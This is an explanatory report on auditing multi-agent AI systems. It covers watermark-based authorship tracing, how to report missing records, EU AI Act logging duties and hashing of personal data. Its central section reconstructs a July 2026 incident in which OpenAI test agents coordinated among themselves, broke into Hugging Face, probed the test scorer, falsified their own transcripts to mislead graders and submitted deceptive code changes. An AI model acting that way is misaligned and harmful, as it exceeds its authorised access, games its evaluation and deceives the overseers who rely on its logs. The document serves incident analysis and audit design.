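A single word isn't enough to identify the agent that wrote it, but over a longer passage the agent's choices fit its own pattern a little better than chance, while their fit with any other agent's pattern averages about zero. The auditor scores the text against every key in a registry and averages the scores over 64 pieces at a time. If the random variation in each piece is independent, this averaging reduces it by a factor of eight (√64). She then divides the text where one agent's lead over the others changes.

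The researchers tried windows of 16 to 256 pieces, and 64 worked best. A contribution much shorter than that may be hard to find. If the finance agent had supplied only one sentence about the customer's credit terms, the auditor might attribute it to the drafting agent, whose text surrounds it.

The main experiment used conversations among four, five or six agents in three arrangements. In a chain, each agent passes work to the next; in a star, the agents communicate through a central one; and in a tree, they branch out from a root. Each of the nine combinations had 484 samples, all written by the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of text pieces to the right agent. At those rates, it would assign roughly 270 to 360 pieces in a packet of 2,000 to the wrong agent.

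The 21.51–24.45% given earlier, for text without any agent identities, isn't directly comparable with this accuracy because it comes from an experiment with different data and a different question. In that experiment, the method first restored the missing identities in Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent tasks, and a language model then tried to name the agent responsible for the failure.

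| Test | Share the method got right | Implicit tracing | Comparison methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote each part? | Text pieces | 81.8–86.7% | 78.6–84.2%, taking the best one for each combination |
| Who caused the failure? Names intact | Failures | 33.13–54.16% | 35.20–54.33% |
| Who caused the failure? Names removed | Failures | 21.51–24.45% | 0–4.17% |

Naming the responsible agent was difficult even with a complete transcript. When agent names were removed, implicit tracing kept 45–65% of its accuracy on intact transcripts. The comparison methods did badly because every agent now had the same generic name, so they had almost no way to produce the right one. Implicit tracing helped much less with locating the decisive step, which it found in 4.45–14.71% of failures when names were removed, compared with 3.17–10.28% for the other methods.

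In the authorship test, where some of the comparison methods also hid signals in the text, the advantage was 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points. Any keyed signal therefore seems to provide much of the benefit. Two language models given only the text attributed less than a third of it correctly.

The signal survives some editing. Cutting the text short, or translating it into French and back, reduced accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points, while translating it into Chinese and back reduced it by more than five. Replacing 10% of the passages with text that lacked the signal lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. Quality did not fall significantly on arithmetic and school mathematics problems, but each set had only 100 problems, so a small loss could have gone undetected.

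Every participant has to enrol in the method before the task starts, so Alice's company can't apply it to a packet that its agents have already written. The agents also need control over how the language model picks its words. For the board packet, both vendors' agents use a model that runs on the provider's machines, so the provider would have to add each agent's signal.

The researchers assume that the agents are honest and don't address deliberate attempts to remove or forge a signal. The auditor checks the text with the same key that the agent used to mark it, so someone with the registry could in principle write text that appears to come from another agent. Digital signatures don't have this weakness, because the public key can check signatures but can't create them. Implicit tracing is therefore better suited to finding leads inside a cooperative group of companies than to proving authorship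 in a lawsuit.

The method also recovers less of the task than the term "execution tracing" suggests, because it shows only the order in which the agents' passages appear in the text. The recovered pattern was close to the true one, with similarity scores from 0.912 to 0.949, where 1 is a perfect match. But if a passage by the finance agent comes before one by the drafting agent, the auditor can't conclude that the finance agent sent anything to the drafting agent. The orchestrator may have received both passages and combined them, and it won't appear in the pattern if it wrote no text. The database query and the four notices won't appear either, because they are actions and leave no passage in the packet.

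### How to report a gap

When some records are missing, an auditor can report that she found no record of an event, but she needs much better evidence to conclude that it did not happen.

| Finding | Evidence it needs | Board-packet example |
|---|---|---|
| It happened | A reliable entry, preferably with a matching one from another custodian | The workflow service sent four notices, and the outsider has her copy |
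| A record is missing | Another record that refers to it | The document store's entry names a parent that the drafting vendor can't produce |
| No record found | A search with known places, dates and identifiers | None of the available logs shows Alice approving the draft |
| It did not happen | A log that captures every such event, and a check that nobody has removed entries | The finance agent didn't query the payroll table, because every query must pass through the database's log and the log matches its witness |

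A missing entry is stronger evidence that an event didn't occur when the log was more likely to show it. Let *q* be the probability that the log would show an event if it had occurred. Finding no entry multiplies the odds that the event occurred by 1 − *q*. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the drafting agent opened last quarter's packet in the document store. If the store keeps 95% of such entries, finding none lowers that probability to about 5%. If it keeps half of them, the probability falls only to about 33%. If the store doesn't log reading at all, the probability stays at 50%.

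The value of *q* should also depend on who kept the log. A store that captures 95% of entries in normal use may be far less likely to show an entry its custodian would want to hide. This is one reason to check for a witness before interpreting the absence of an entry.

An AI assistant that summarises the logs needs to make the same distinction. Tallam's benchmark for incomplete evidence uses artificial document collections, and each scenario has a key that specifies what a complete answer would require. The benchmark can therefore test separately whether a system recognises that relevant evidence lies beyond the user's access and whether it reports the gap clearly enough for someone to act on. A company could test its own assistant similarly by hiding one vendor's records of a task whose history the company already knows.

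In a useful report of a gap, the auditor states where she searched, what those logs would normally contain and what they could have missed. For the credit terms, she might write: "The document store has no record of any agent opening last quarter's packet between 10:31 and 10:45 on 6 October. The store logs every document that an agent opens, and its log matches the fingerprint that an outside witness stored at 11:00. The drafting vendor may have had its own copy, which the store's log would not cover. On 20 November, we asked the vendor for its log, and it replied that it had deleted the entries for 6 October."

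## How was the July 2026 Hugging Face incident reconstructed?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At least four teams have published reconstructions. They worked from different records, and their accounts disagree in several places.

Alice's board packet began with an approval that an auditor could follow from system to system. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI had approved the tests, but nobody at either company approved the work that crossed into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions limited each agent to one intended way of solving its task.

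OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them left messages for each other on a server inside the company, and some began assigning work to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. If an auditor traced the delegation chain through these messages, it would end at that kind of agent, without a person's approval of the delegation.

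### Seven log stores and four custodians

The published accounts mention at least seven places that held records of the incident. A transcript here is the record of one agent's run, including its actions and written reasoning.

| | Log store | Custodian | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Platform logs | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 2 | Two public repositories where agents left files | Hugging Face | HiddenLayer |
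| 3 | Agents' logs on an outside machine | The customer that rented the machine | Hugging Face |
| 4 | Messages between agents | OpenAI | OpenAI, METR |
| 5 | Agents' transcripts | OpenAI | OpenAI, METR |
| 6 | Security alerts and infrastructure logs | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 7 | Files in an outside storage account | A storage company that OpenAI doesn't name | OpenAI |

The true count is probably higher than seven stores and four custodians, because the sixth row must combine several systems, and other public web services carried some of the agents' traffic and may have kept records of it. The listed count is slightly lower than the board packet's, but Alice's auditor could start with a list of suppliers, whereas Hugging Face started with its own logs and did not know who else was involved.

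Nobody appears to have queried all seven stores. Each team could therefore answer some questions much better than others.

### What each team could establish

Hugging Face published a timeline of the intrusion on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the timeline has four named authors, gives times to the minute and quotes commands word for word. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of it. The company recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into some 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, almost 108 hours.

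Most of the reconstruction came from logs that the agents had left on the outside machine. Hugging Face matched these to its own platform logs, so for each matched action it had evidence that an agent had attempted it and that the platform had received it. The total number of actions includes only those the company could recover. It also doesn't show how many agents were involved, since one agent can take thousands of actions.

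OpenAI's reconstruction covered the longest period, with the table of events in its technical report running from 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the shared server, to 20 July. Its investigators could trace the behaviour back into the models' training, which no outsider could have done from Hugging Face's logs. According to OpenAI's summary of the report, the security company CrowdStrike was among the advisers who helped validate the findings. Chaos Labs, in an account of a talk by two OpenAI employees, says seven billion logs were reviewed, but that figure isn't in OpenAI's written report.

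OpenAI was investigating itself, and readers can't check some of its negative findings because it often reports finding no evidence of an event without saying which logs would have shown it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent Wijk and Cotra to OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt, of the AI-safety research group Redwood Research, joined them under a contract with METR. They spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and colleagues recovered more than 70,000 messages and files from a copy of the server's contents. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. They estimated that 700 agents took part in the attack.

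To check how complete their set of transcripts was, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Even if all 100 had matched, a sample of that size could not rule out that about 3% of the roughly 63,000 messages, or about 1,900, came from agents missing from the set.

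This check also started from messages that had survived, so its sample could not include any that an agent had deleted. To find deletions, an investigator has to search the transcripts for messages that are no longer on the server. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for attempts to edit or delete messages and found some, but none that had succeeded.

Other gaps were easier to see. Many transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because its working environment had been reset to an earlier state. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI had switched to a new, empty server on 6 July, so the team saw only one transcript and no messages from before that date. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage, so the earlier messages may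 still exist.

The fourth team, from the security company HiddenLayer, used only publicly accessible material. Its report, *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), describes two public repositories that the company's monitoring found during the incident. The researchers catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, including the agents' own tools, command output and copies of stolen files. The uploads span eight hours and 36 minutes on 11 and 12 July, about 8% of the period in Hugging Face's timeline. Only part of the agents' activity in those hours passed through the two repositories.

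| Team | Period covered | Published | Days after the last recovered action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 16 July (disclosure), 27 July (timeline) | 3 and 14 |
| HiddenLayer | 11–12 July | 31 July | 18 |
| OpenAI | 20 April–20 July | 21 July (first statement), 26 August (report) | 8 and 44 |
| METR and Redwood Research | Mostly 7–13 July | 26 August | 44 |

### How two investigations became one

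Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), three days later. By then it had revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the incident to law enforcement, but it still didn't know which model was behind the intrusion.

The incident responder in the board-packet example could accept a rough answer if it came within hours. Here, a rough answer was enough to protect Hugging Face but not to stop the agents. Only OpenAI, the custodian at the source, could shut down its tests, which kept running until 19 July. Its staff began shutting them down that day after an alert about unusual activity on their own systems, but OpenAI still had no indication that its agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face.

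On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files from the outside storage account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its responsibility through this request, because Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

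The matching credentials were weak evidence on their own, since two unrelated intruders can obtain the same leaked credential. OpenAI concluded from the match only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the name of OpenAI's internal server and the same storage account that appeared in OpenAI's case. An unrelated intruder is unlikely to have left both.

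OpenAI announced its role the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the source was publicly identified five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Neither company could have established the link from its own logs, because OpenAI had agents with another company's credentials and Hugging Face had an intruder it could not identify.

Describing the size of the attack also required records from both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face could show which of its machines and files the agents had reached, but it saw only a swarm of short-lived environments. The estimate of 700 agents came from OpenAI's messages and transcripts. Wijk and colleagues relied on the two companies' timelines for technical details of what happened inside Hugging Face.

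Joining the accounts can also suggest connections that appear in none of them. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. The last upload in HiddenLayer's catalogue is from 01:38 that night. The agents that used the two repositories may have been among those that stopped, in which case the uploads ended because of something that happened inside OpenAI. But close timing is weak evidence, as Alice's two database queries showed. To confirm the connection, an investigator would need to trace some of the last uploads to particular transcripts.

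### Where the accounts disagree

The most important disagreement is over the agents' goal. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal the test answers. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later softened its wording about answers and wrote of apparent connections instead. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

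Their explanation better fits the fact that many of the agents could already work out the answer the test expected. These agents held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. An agent in that position gains much more from finding out what the scorer checks than from stealing answers.

Hugging Face could hardly have discovered the agents' motive from its own logs, because an agent looking for answers and an agent looking for details of the scorer would search many of the same files. HiddenLayer similarly found nothing in the recovered tools to distinguish them from those of an intruder with much broader aims. An investigator needed the agents' reasoning and messages to tell the motives apart, and only OpenAI had those.

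The conclusion still depends on what the agents wrote, and reasoning text can leave out the real cause of an action. These agents at least wrote openly about cheating, and Wijk and colleagues found them uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even while they were trying to disguise their actions. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen that report before publication, so neither report responds to the other.

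Some differences between the accounts are matters of definition. OpenAI dates the first message-board entry on the new server to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues at METR date the main board to about 23:00. They add that the agent that started the board had discovered how to create entries there seven hours before it sent its first message, so OpenAI may have counted the first entry and METR the first message.

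The two companies' timelines also differ on when the agents first had full administrative control of an outside machine. In Hugging Face's timeline, as Dubach reports it, the first recovered command run with that control was at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table lists the first confirmed access of that kind at 11:34, and a gap of seven and a half hours is too long to be an ordinary clock error. Hugging Face had logs from the machine itself, so its time may be more accurate, or the two companies may have applied different standards of proof.

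OpenAI's description of its own model also changed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company's July statement, which described one of the models as an even more capable "pre-release" model. In August, OpenAI described it as an internal research model that it had never intended to release. The later description comes from a fuller investigation, though OpenAI is the only source for it. Dubach argues that such changes are not a failure of public reporting as long as the companies date them, because a dated correction preserves what each organisation knew at the time.

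According to OpenAI's report, the company collaborated with Hugging Face during the response, so findings on which their two accounts agree may not be independent.

### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, many looked for ways to change what the transcripts would show, and some succeeded. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, that an agent had appeared to run one command while a different one ran. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

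All the cases they found were small experiments of this kind and easy to spot, but they can't rule out subtler ones. Their automated search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board, and a well-made falsification would be hard to see. They argue, reasonably but indirectly, that a large hidden deception is unlikely, because they would have expected to find some moderately ambitious attempts too and found none.

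OpenAI's report seems to contradict Wijk and colleagues, who found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two teams may have been looking at different logs, or OpenAI may mean that no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it. In that case, the logs could still be wrong, because the output could have been false when the system stored it.

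Hash chains and witnesses would not have caught this, since they protect an entry only after the system has written it. An auditor needs a second record of the same action from a system that the agent can't influence. If a transcript shows a harmless command at 14:05 and Hugging Face's platform received a request from that agent at the same moment, the transcript is wrong or incomplete.

The same caution applies to the other stores. OpenAI copied the messages from its server on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrative control of the systems it ran on. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that an agent altered the messages, but they had no transcripts from that day to check. Hugging Face relied mainly on logs from a machine that the agents had controlled, so the match with its platform logs was an important check. The company also says it had to separate real effects from decoy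 activity. It doesn't give the number of decoys, so it isn't clear how many of the 17,600 actions had real effects.

### Code that may never have run

HiddenLayer's researchers read the files they had retrieved without running any of them. A tool's source code showed what an agent had prepared to do, but not whether the agent had used the tool or whether it had worked. The researchers needed a command's output or a copied file to establish that, and the retrieved files included some of both. They couldn't determine the purpose of one change to a software image.

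OpenAI's report gives an example of the difference, in which agents put a substitute software image on the company's server, where other test machines might have run it. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any machine had run the image. An investigator with only the agents' files might have counted this as a successful attack on OpenAI's systems, while one with only the test machines' logs might have missed the attempt.

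In the board-packet case, the equivalent would be finding a draft notice to an outsider in the drafting agent's files. The draft would show that the agent had written the notice, but the auditor would still have to ask the workflow vendor whether anyone sent it.

### What the AI analysts got right and wrong

Hugging Face and METR's team both had more material than people could read, and both used AI systems for most of the reading. Hugging Face ran AI agents over its full log of the attack to rebuild the timeline and list the credentials involved. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the result.

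The company first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because an investigator's log of an attack looks much like an attack. It then switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters at OpenAI, which turned them off for the investigation.

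METR's team used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers couldn't have covered the material in the time available without these agents, but they describe the work as often unreliable. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under an innocent description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

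Another drawback of using GPT-5.6 Sol as an investigator was that it was one of the two models in the attack, where it made up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but don't claim that they would have noticed. A second model from another developer, working separately on a sample of the transcripts, would have given them findings to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's.

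The human researchers also made mistakes. The agents had picked their own names, and the researchers took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of a central agent.

### Would a shared task identifier have helped?

Before 6 July, many of the test environments used the same credential for the shared server, so the account names in the server's entries did not distinguish one agent from another. METR's team later received its transcripts through text searches. The first search, for signs of the intrusion, returned about 285 transcripts, and the second, for the name of the message board, returned 1,196. If the server had attached each run's identifier to every entry it stored, OpenAI could have listed the runs behind the messages in one query, saving a good deal of work.

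| Gap | Would a shared identifier have closed it? |
|---|---|
| Which agents wrote the messages | Yes, if the server added it to each entry |
| Who was behind the intrusion at Hugging Face | Only if it had reached Hugging Face |
| Which message led to which action | No, that takes a reference from one entry to another |
| When each action took place | No |
| What the agents did in the parts missing from transcripts | No |
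| Whether a command's output was genuine | No |
| Why the agents did it | No |

It would probably have failed at the boundary, because these agents wrote their own requests and sent them through machines that had no part in the test. Hugging Face's logs might have contained the name of a stolen credential's owner, which would have pointed an auditor to the wrong person. Nobody had approved the work, so a Mission would not have covered it either.

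The attack also spanned many tasks. Each of the 700 agents had its own test to complete, so a search for one task's identifier would have returned only one agent's share of the attack. To see the whole attack, an auditor would have had to follow the messages from agent to agent, as Wijk and colleagues did. To do this in PROV, she would need a `used` relation from each action to the message that prompted it.

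A server name, a storage account and some credentials connected the two companies' records, though no one had designed them for that purpose. A company that tests agents could make such a match quicker by keeping a searchable list of its server names and outgoing addresses, and by giving other companies a contact who will check suspicious entries against it. Hugging Face could then have asked about OpenAI's server name as soon as it appeared in the logs.

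## Who must keep the records, and who may read them together?

Hugging Face and OpenAI could compare their records because both had kept them and agreed to share what they found. A customer whose credit terms leaked in a board packet can't count on the companies involved to do either. The European Union's AI Act makes some companies keep logs and lets regulators read them, but it barely addresses whether one company's logs can be joined to another's.

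### What the AI Act requires

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are AI systems used in certain regulated products (Annex I) or for certain sensitive purposes (Annex III), such as recruitment or judging a person's creditworthiness. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

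| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Where relevant, the instructions explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give an authority access to those logs on a reasoned request |
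| 25 | Provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs of events that help to identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and monitor its operation in use. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. These must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

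Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A company whose rejected job applicants have a year to sue would struggle to justify keeping them for only six months. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the provider must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. In the ninth year, an authority could therefore still read how the logging worked after the logs had been deleted.

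None of this applies yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for Annex III systems. The Council of the EU's text (2026) moves that deadline to 2 December 2027 and the deadline for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by their deadline come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

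### Would these duties produce a joined record?

The board packet would probably fall outside the rules even after 2027, because preparing one isn't among the uses in Annex III. Suppose instead that Alice asks the same assistant to shortlist job applicants. The orchestrator has a vendor's screening agent rank them, and a workflow service then invites the best ten to interview. If the screening agent is the only high-risk system, the duties look like this:

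| Log | Custodian | Must the custodian keep it under Article 19 or 26? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening agent, copy at the vendor | Screening vendor | Yes, at least six months |
| Screening agent, copy at the company | Alice's company | Yes, at least six months |
| Orchestrator | Alice's company | No |
| Workflow service | Workflow vendor | No |
| Language model | Model provider | No |

An applicant who complains in the fifth month could learn from the surviving logs how the agent ranked her, but the log of what Alice asked the agent to look for might be gone.

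The answer changes if the law treats the arrangement as one high-risk system. Article 12 requires traceability of "the functioning" of the system, and someone who combines five programs into a recruitment system can hardly trace its functioning from only one of them. Alice's company might then be the provider, because under Article 25 a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Using a general-purpose orchestrator on job applicants could well count as such a change.

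Even if the boundary is drawn widely, both retention duties cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The workflow vendor's log isn't under the company's control, so the company has to obtain it through the contract. Article 25 requires a written agreement with suppliers whose tools or services form part of a high-risk system, and the amendment allows fines for breaching that duty. The agreement has to cover what the provider needs for its own compliance, which may or may not include matching log entries for one applicant. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on Articles 12, 25 and 26, which could settle both points.

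Keeping every log would still leave the entries unlinked, because Article 12 doesn't require a task identifier, a reference to the calling system or a common clock. Zhao and colleagues add that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical system logs also record too little about work shared between people and AI, because failures often come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. A log could show that a person clicked "approve" on the shortlist without showing whether she had been told that approving it was her job.

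The Act is more useful on who may read the records. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces these rules, can request the screening vendor's logs under Article 21, and deployers must cooperate with it. Under the amended Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain information through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. One public body could therefore collect logs from several companies and join them, but these articles don't give the applicant that power.

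### Two logging standards that are nearly ready

Much of the detail that Article 12 omits will come from technical standards. Once the EU lists a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Logging of events in AI systems | Logging, as part 1 of a framework on trustworthy AI |
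| Written by | International committee | European committee |
| Stage in mid-2026 | Final production before publication | Draft sent to national members for comment |

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that neither standard was final. At that time, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* listed up to seven weeks for the remaining production steps, so the international standard has probably been published since. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists the European adoption for publication on 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which contains the other standard, reached its enquiry stage in May 2026, and comments can still change it.

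ISO's abstract describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging. A shared information model could save an auditor some work translating field names, such as deciding whether "user" means a person or an agent. The abstract doesn't mention tasks that pass between systems. Two vendors could both conform to such a standard and still produce logs with no common value that an auditor could search for to match their records.

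### Does the orchestrator's operator have to keep the trail together?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents that divides the work of making agents auditable among three parties. Agent developers build the logging, including records of rejected plans and of how retrieved information affected a decision. Deployers configure the logging for their own use and protect the logs. Where several agents work together, keeping the audit trail coherent "falls to whoever operates the orchestration layer".

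This recommendation has no legal force, but it names the right party for the board packet. Alice's company runs the orchestrator, which chose the agents and sent each its job, so the company can create the task identifier and keep a list of where the work went. It also signs the contracts and can refuse to buy from a vendor that won't return the identifier in its logs. But it can't see the drafting agent's footnote checker, so the rule would work better if it applied again at each level, with the drafting vendor responsible for the agents that its own agent starts.

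Suppose Alice's company also has an agent that buys office equipment by negotiating with a supplier's sales agent. Each company runs its own orchestrator, and neither orchestrator assigns work to the other. After forty messages, the two agents agree on 30 laptops, but delivery is due on Friday in the buyer's log and the following Wednesday in the seller's. Each operator has kept a coherent trail of its own side, as the Consensus recommends, but nobody has a duty to reconcile the two.

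The companies could fill the gap before negotiations begin:

- The agent that sends the first message creates an identifier for the negotiation, and the other must repeat it in every reply.
- Each agent signs its messages and returns a signed receipt for the ones it gets.
- Before the order takes effect, both agents sign one summary of the terms.
- Both companies keep the messages for the same period, and name someone who may read both sides in a dispute.

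The signed summary would put the delivery date in one document that neither company could disown. The arrangement doesn't give either company the right to read the other's private log, and it shouldn't, because the buyer's log may show that its agent would have paid 20% more.

A marketplace that hosted both agents could do the same job, since it would handle every message and could number them. But it would then hold a commercially valuable record of what everyone was willing to trade, and both companies would have to trust it. The Consensus also provides no solution for agents that organise themselves. In the Hugging Face incident, agents assigned work to one another on a server that OpenAI owned but had not set up for that purpose, so OpenAI didn't know it was operating such a layer.

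### Six months, thirty days or nothing

For many agents, the best evidence of why they acted is the text sent to the language model, and every call sends that text outside the company. According to Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a post on a security blog, OpenAI's published API terms set a default retention period of 30 days. Some customers negotiate zero-data-retention terms to protect confidential material, in which case OpenAI does not retain the text.

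| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk system, held by its provider or deployer | At least six months |
| OpenAI's copy of a customer's calls, by default | 30 days |
| The same copy under zero-data-retention terms | Not kept |

These periods are legally compatible because the six-month duty falls on the provider and deployer of the high-risk system, and a company that supplies only the underlying model is normally neither. But OpenAI's default copy and the workflow vendor's log would both be gone six weeks after the board packet went out.

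Zero retention also leaves the drafting vendor's own log as the only record of what the footnote checker read, because the model provider keeps no copy. A company that wants both secrecy and evidence could have the model provider sign a fingerprint of each input and output and return it immediately, without keeping any text. An auditor could later check the vendor's log against the signed fingerprints. I expect few providers offer this today without being asked.

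<br>

Darinor recommends that a company save the full input just before each call, in storage that its agents can add to but can't read or change. The company's run log then needs only a fingerprint of the saved copy and a pointer to it. That works for agents the company runs itself, but the finance and drafting vendors assemble their own inputs, so the company would have to require the same practice in their contracts.

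### Why the joined record reveals more than its parts

The workflow vendor knows four email addresses but not what the packet contains, while the finance vendor knows the quarter's revenue but not who received it. Someone with the joined record can see that a named outsider opened unpublished figures at 10:57. Joined records of all Alice's tasks would also show when she works, what she asks for twice and how long she looks at a draft before approving it, so her employer could use the audit system to monitor her.

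The vendors also risk exposing the methods they sell. Article 25 of the AI Act protects trade secrets in its provisions on handing a system over to a new provider, but not expressly in its paragraph on supplier agreements, so vendors will have to rely on general trade-secret law and the terms they negotiate. Bengio and colleagues point out that logs are also a target for attackers because they can contain sensitive inputs and tool parameters.

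Access by role reduces the exposure, because the people who need the history rarely need all of it:

| Reader | What she needs | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Incident responder | Systems touched, live tokens, recipients | The text of the packet |
| Internal auditor | Approvals, permissions, arguments of each call | Other tasks, and vendors' instructions to their agents |
| Regulator | Whatever its legal request covers | Material outside the request |
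| Customer whose terms leaked | Entries about its own information | Everyone else's figures and names |

The company should log each of these readings too, and might require a second person's consent before anyone opens the full text.

Redaction can break some of the integrity checks. If the workflow vendor signed its entry as one block and the company blacks out three addresses, the signature no longer matches. The vendor can avoid this by fingerprinting each field separately and signing the list of fingerprints. The company can then show the customer one field and only the fingerprints of the others, and the customer can still check the signature. The company should mark each redacted field as withheld, because an unexplained blank looks like a missing record.

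### When is a hash still personal data?

Fingerprints give little protection to values that are easy to guess, such as email addresses. If Alice's company has 5,000 employees, anyone with the staff list can hash every address in well under a second and look for a match. A nine-digit American social security number has a billion possible values, and a laptop that computes five million hashes a second can try them all in 200 seconds.

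If every log replaces Alice's address with the same 64-character fingerprint, an auditor can join the logs. This also lets anyone reading them follow her through all of them without learning her name. If one entry elsewhere pairs the fingerprint with her name, it identifies her in every log, so the fingerprint is still personal data.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data is personal if someone can connect it to an individual using additional information. Whether it is personal for a particular recipient depends on whether that recipient could realistically make the connection. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes is not automatically personal for everyone who receives it. The same fingerprint could therefore be personal data for Alice's company, which has the staff list, but not for a witness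 with no reasonable way to find out whose it is.

Adding a secret random value, called a salt, before hashing defeats the guessing. With a 128-bit salt, an attacker who doesn't have it would face 2¹²⁸ possible salts for each address. But if every entry has its own salt, Alice's address produces a different fingerprint each time, and an auditor can't use it to join entries unless the custodians give the auditor the salts. Pairwise identifiers involve the same tradeoff.

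Salts also make it easier to erase personal data without breaking a hash chain. Under the GDPR, a person can ask a company to erase her data in certain circumstances, but deleting her address from the middle of the chain would break the chain. If the chain contains only a salted fingerprint of the address, the company can delete the address and the salt, and the chain still verifies. Nobody can then practically connect the remaining fingerprint to her. An auditor would still know that the service had notified someone, but not whom.

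The company may sometimes refuse an erasure request, because the GDPR makes exceptions for data that the company is legally required to keep and for data it needs for legal claims. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require logs to be kept for at least six months unless data-protection law provides otherwise, so the minimum is less firm than datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* suggests by treating it as a legal baseline for retention schedules. The board packet isn't high-risk, so the company can't rely on the AI Act there and needs another reason for keeping each log, such as security. Joining the logs is a further use of the data and needs its own justification. If the company has passed an address to an outside auditor, it generally has to tell the auditor when that address is erased.

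### A joined record that regulators did build

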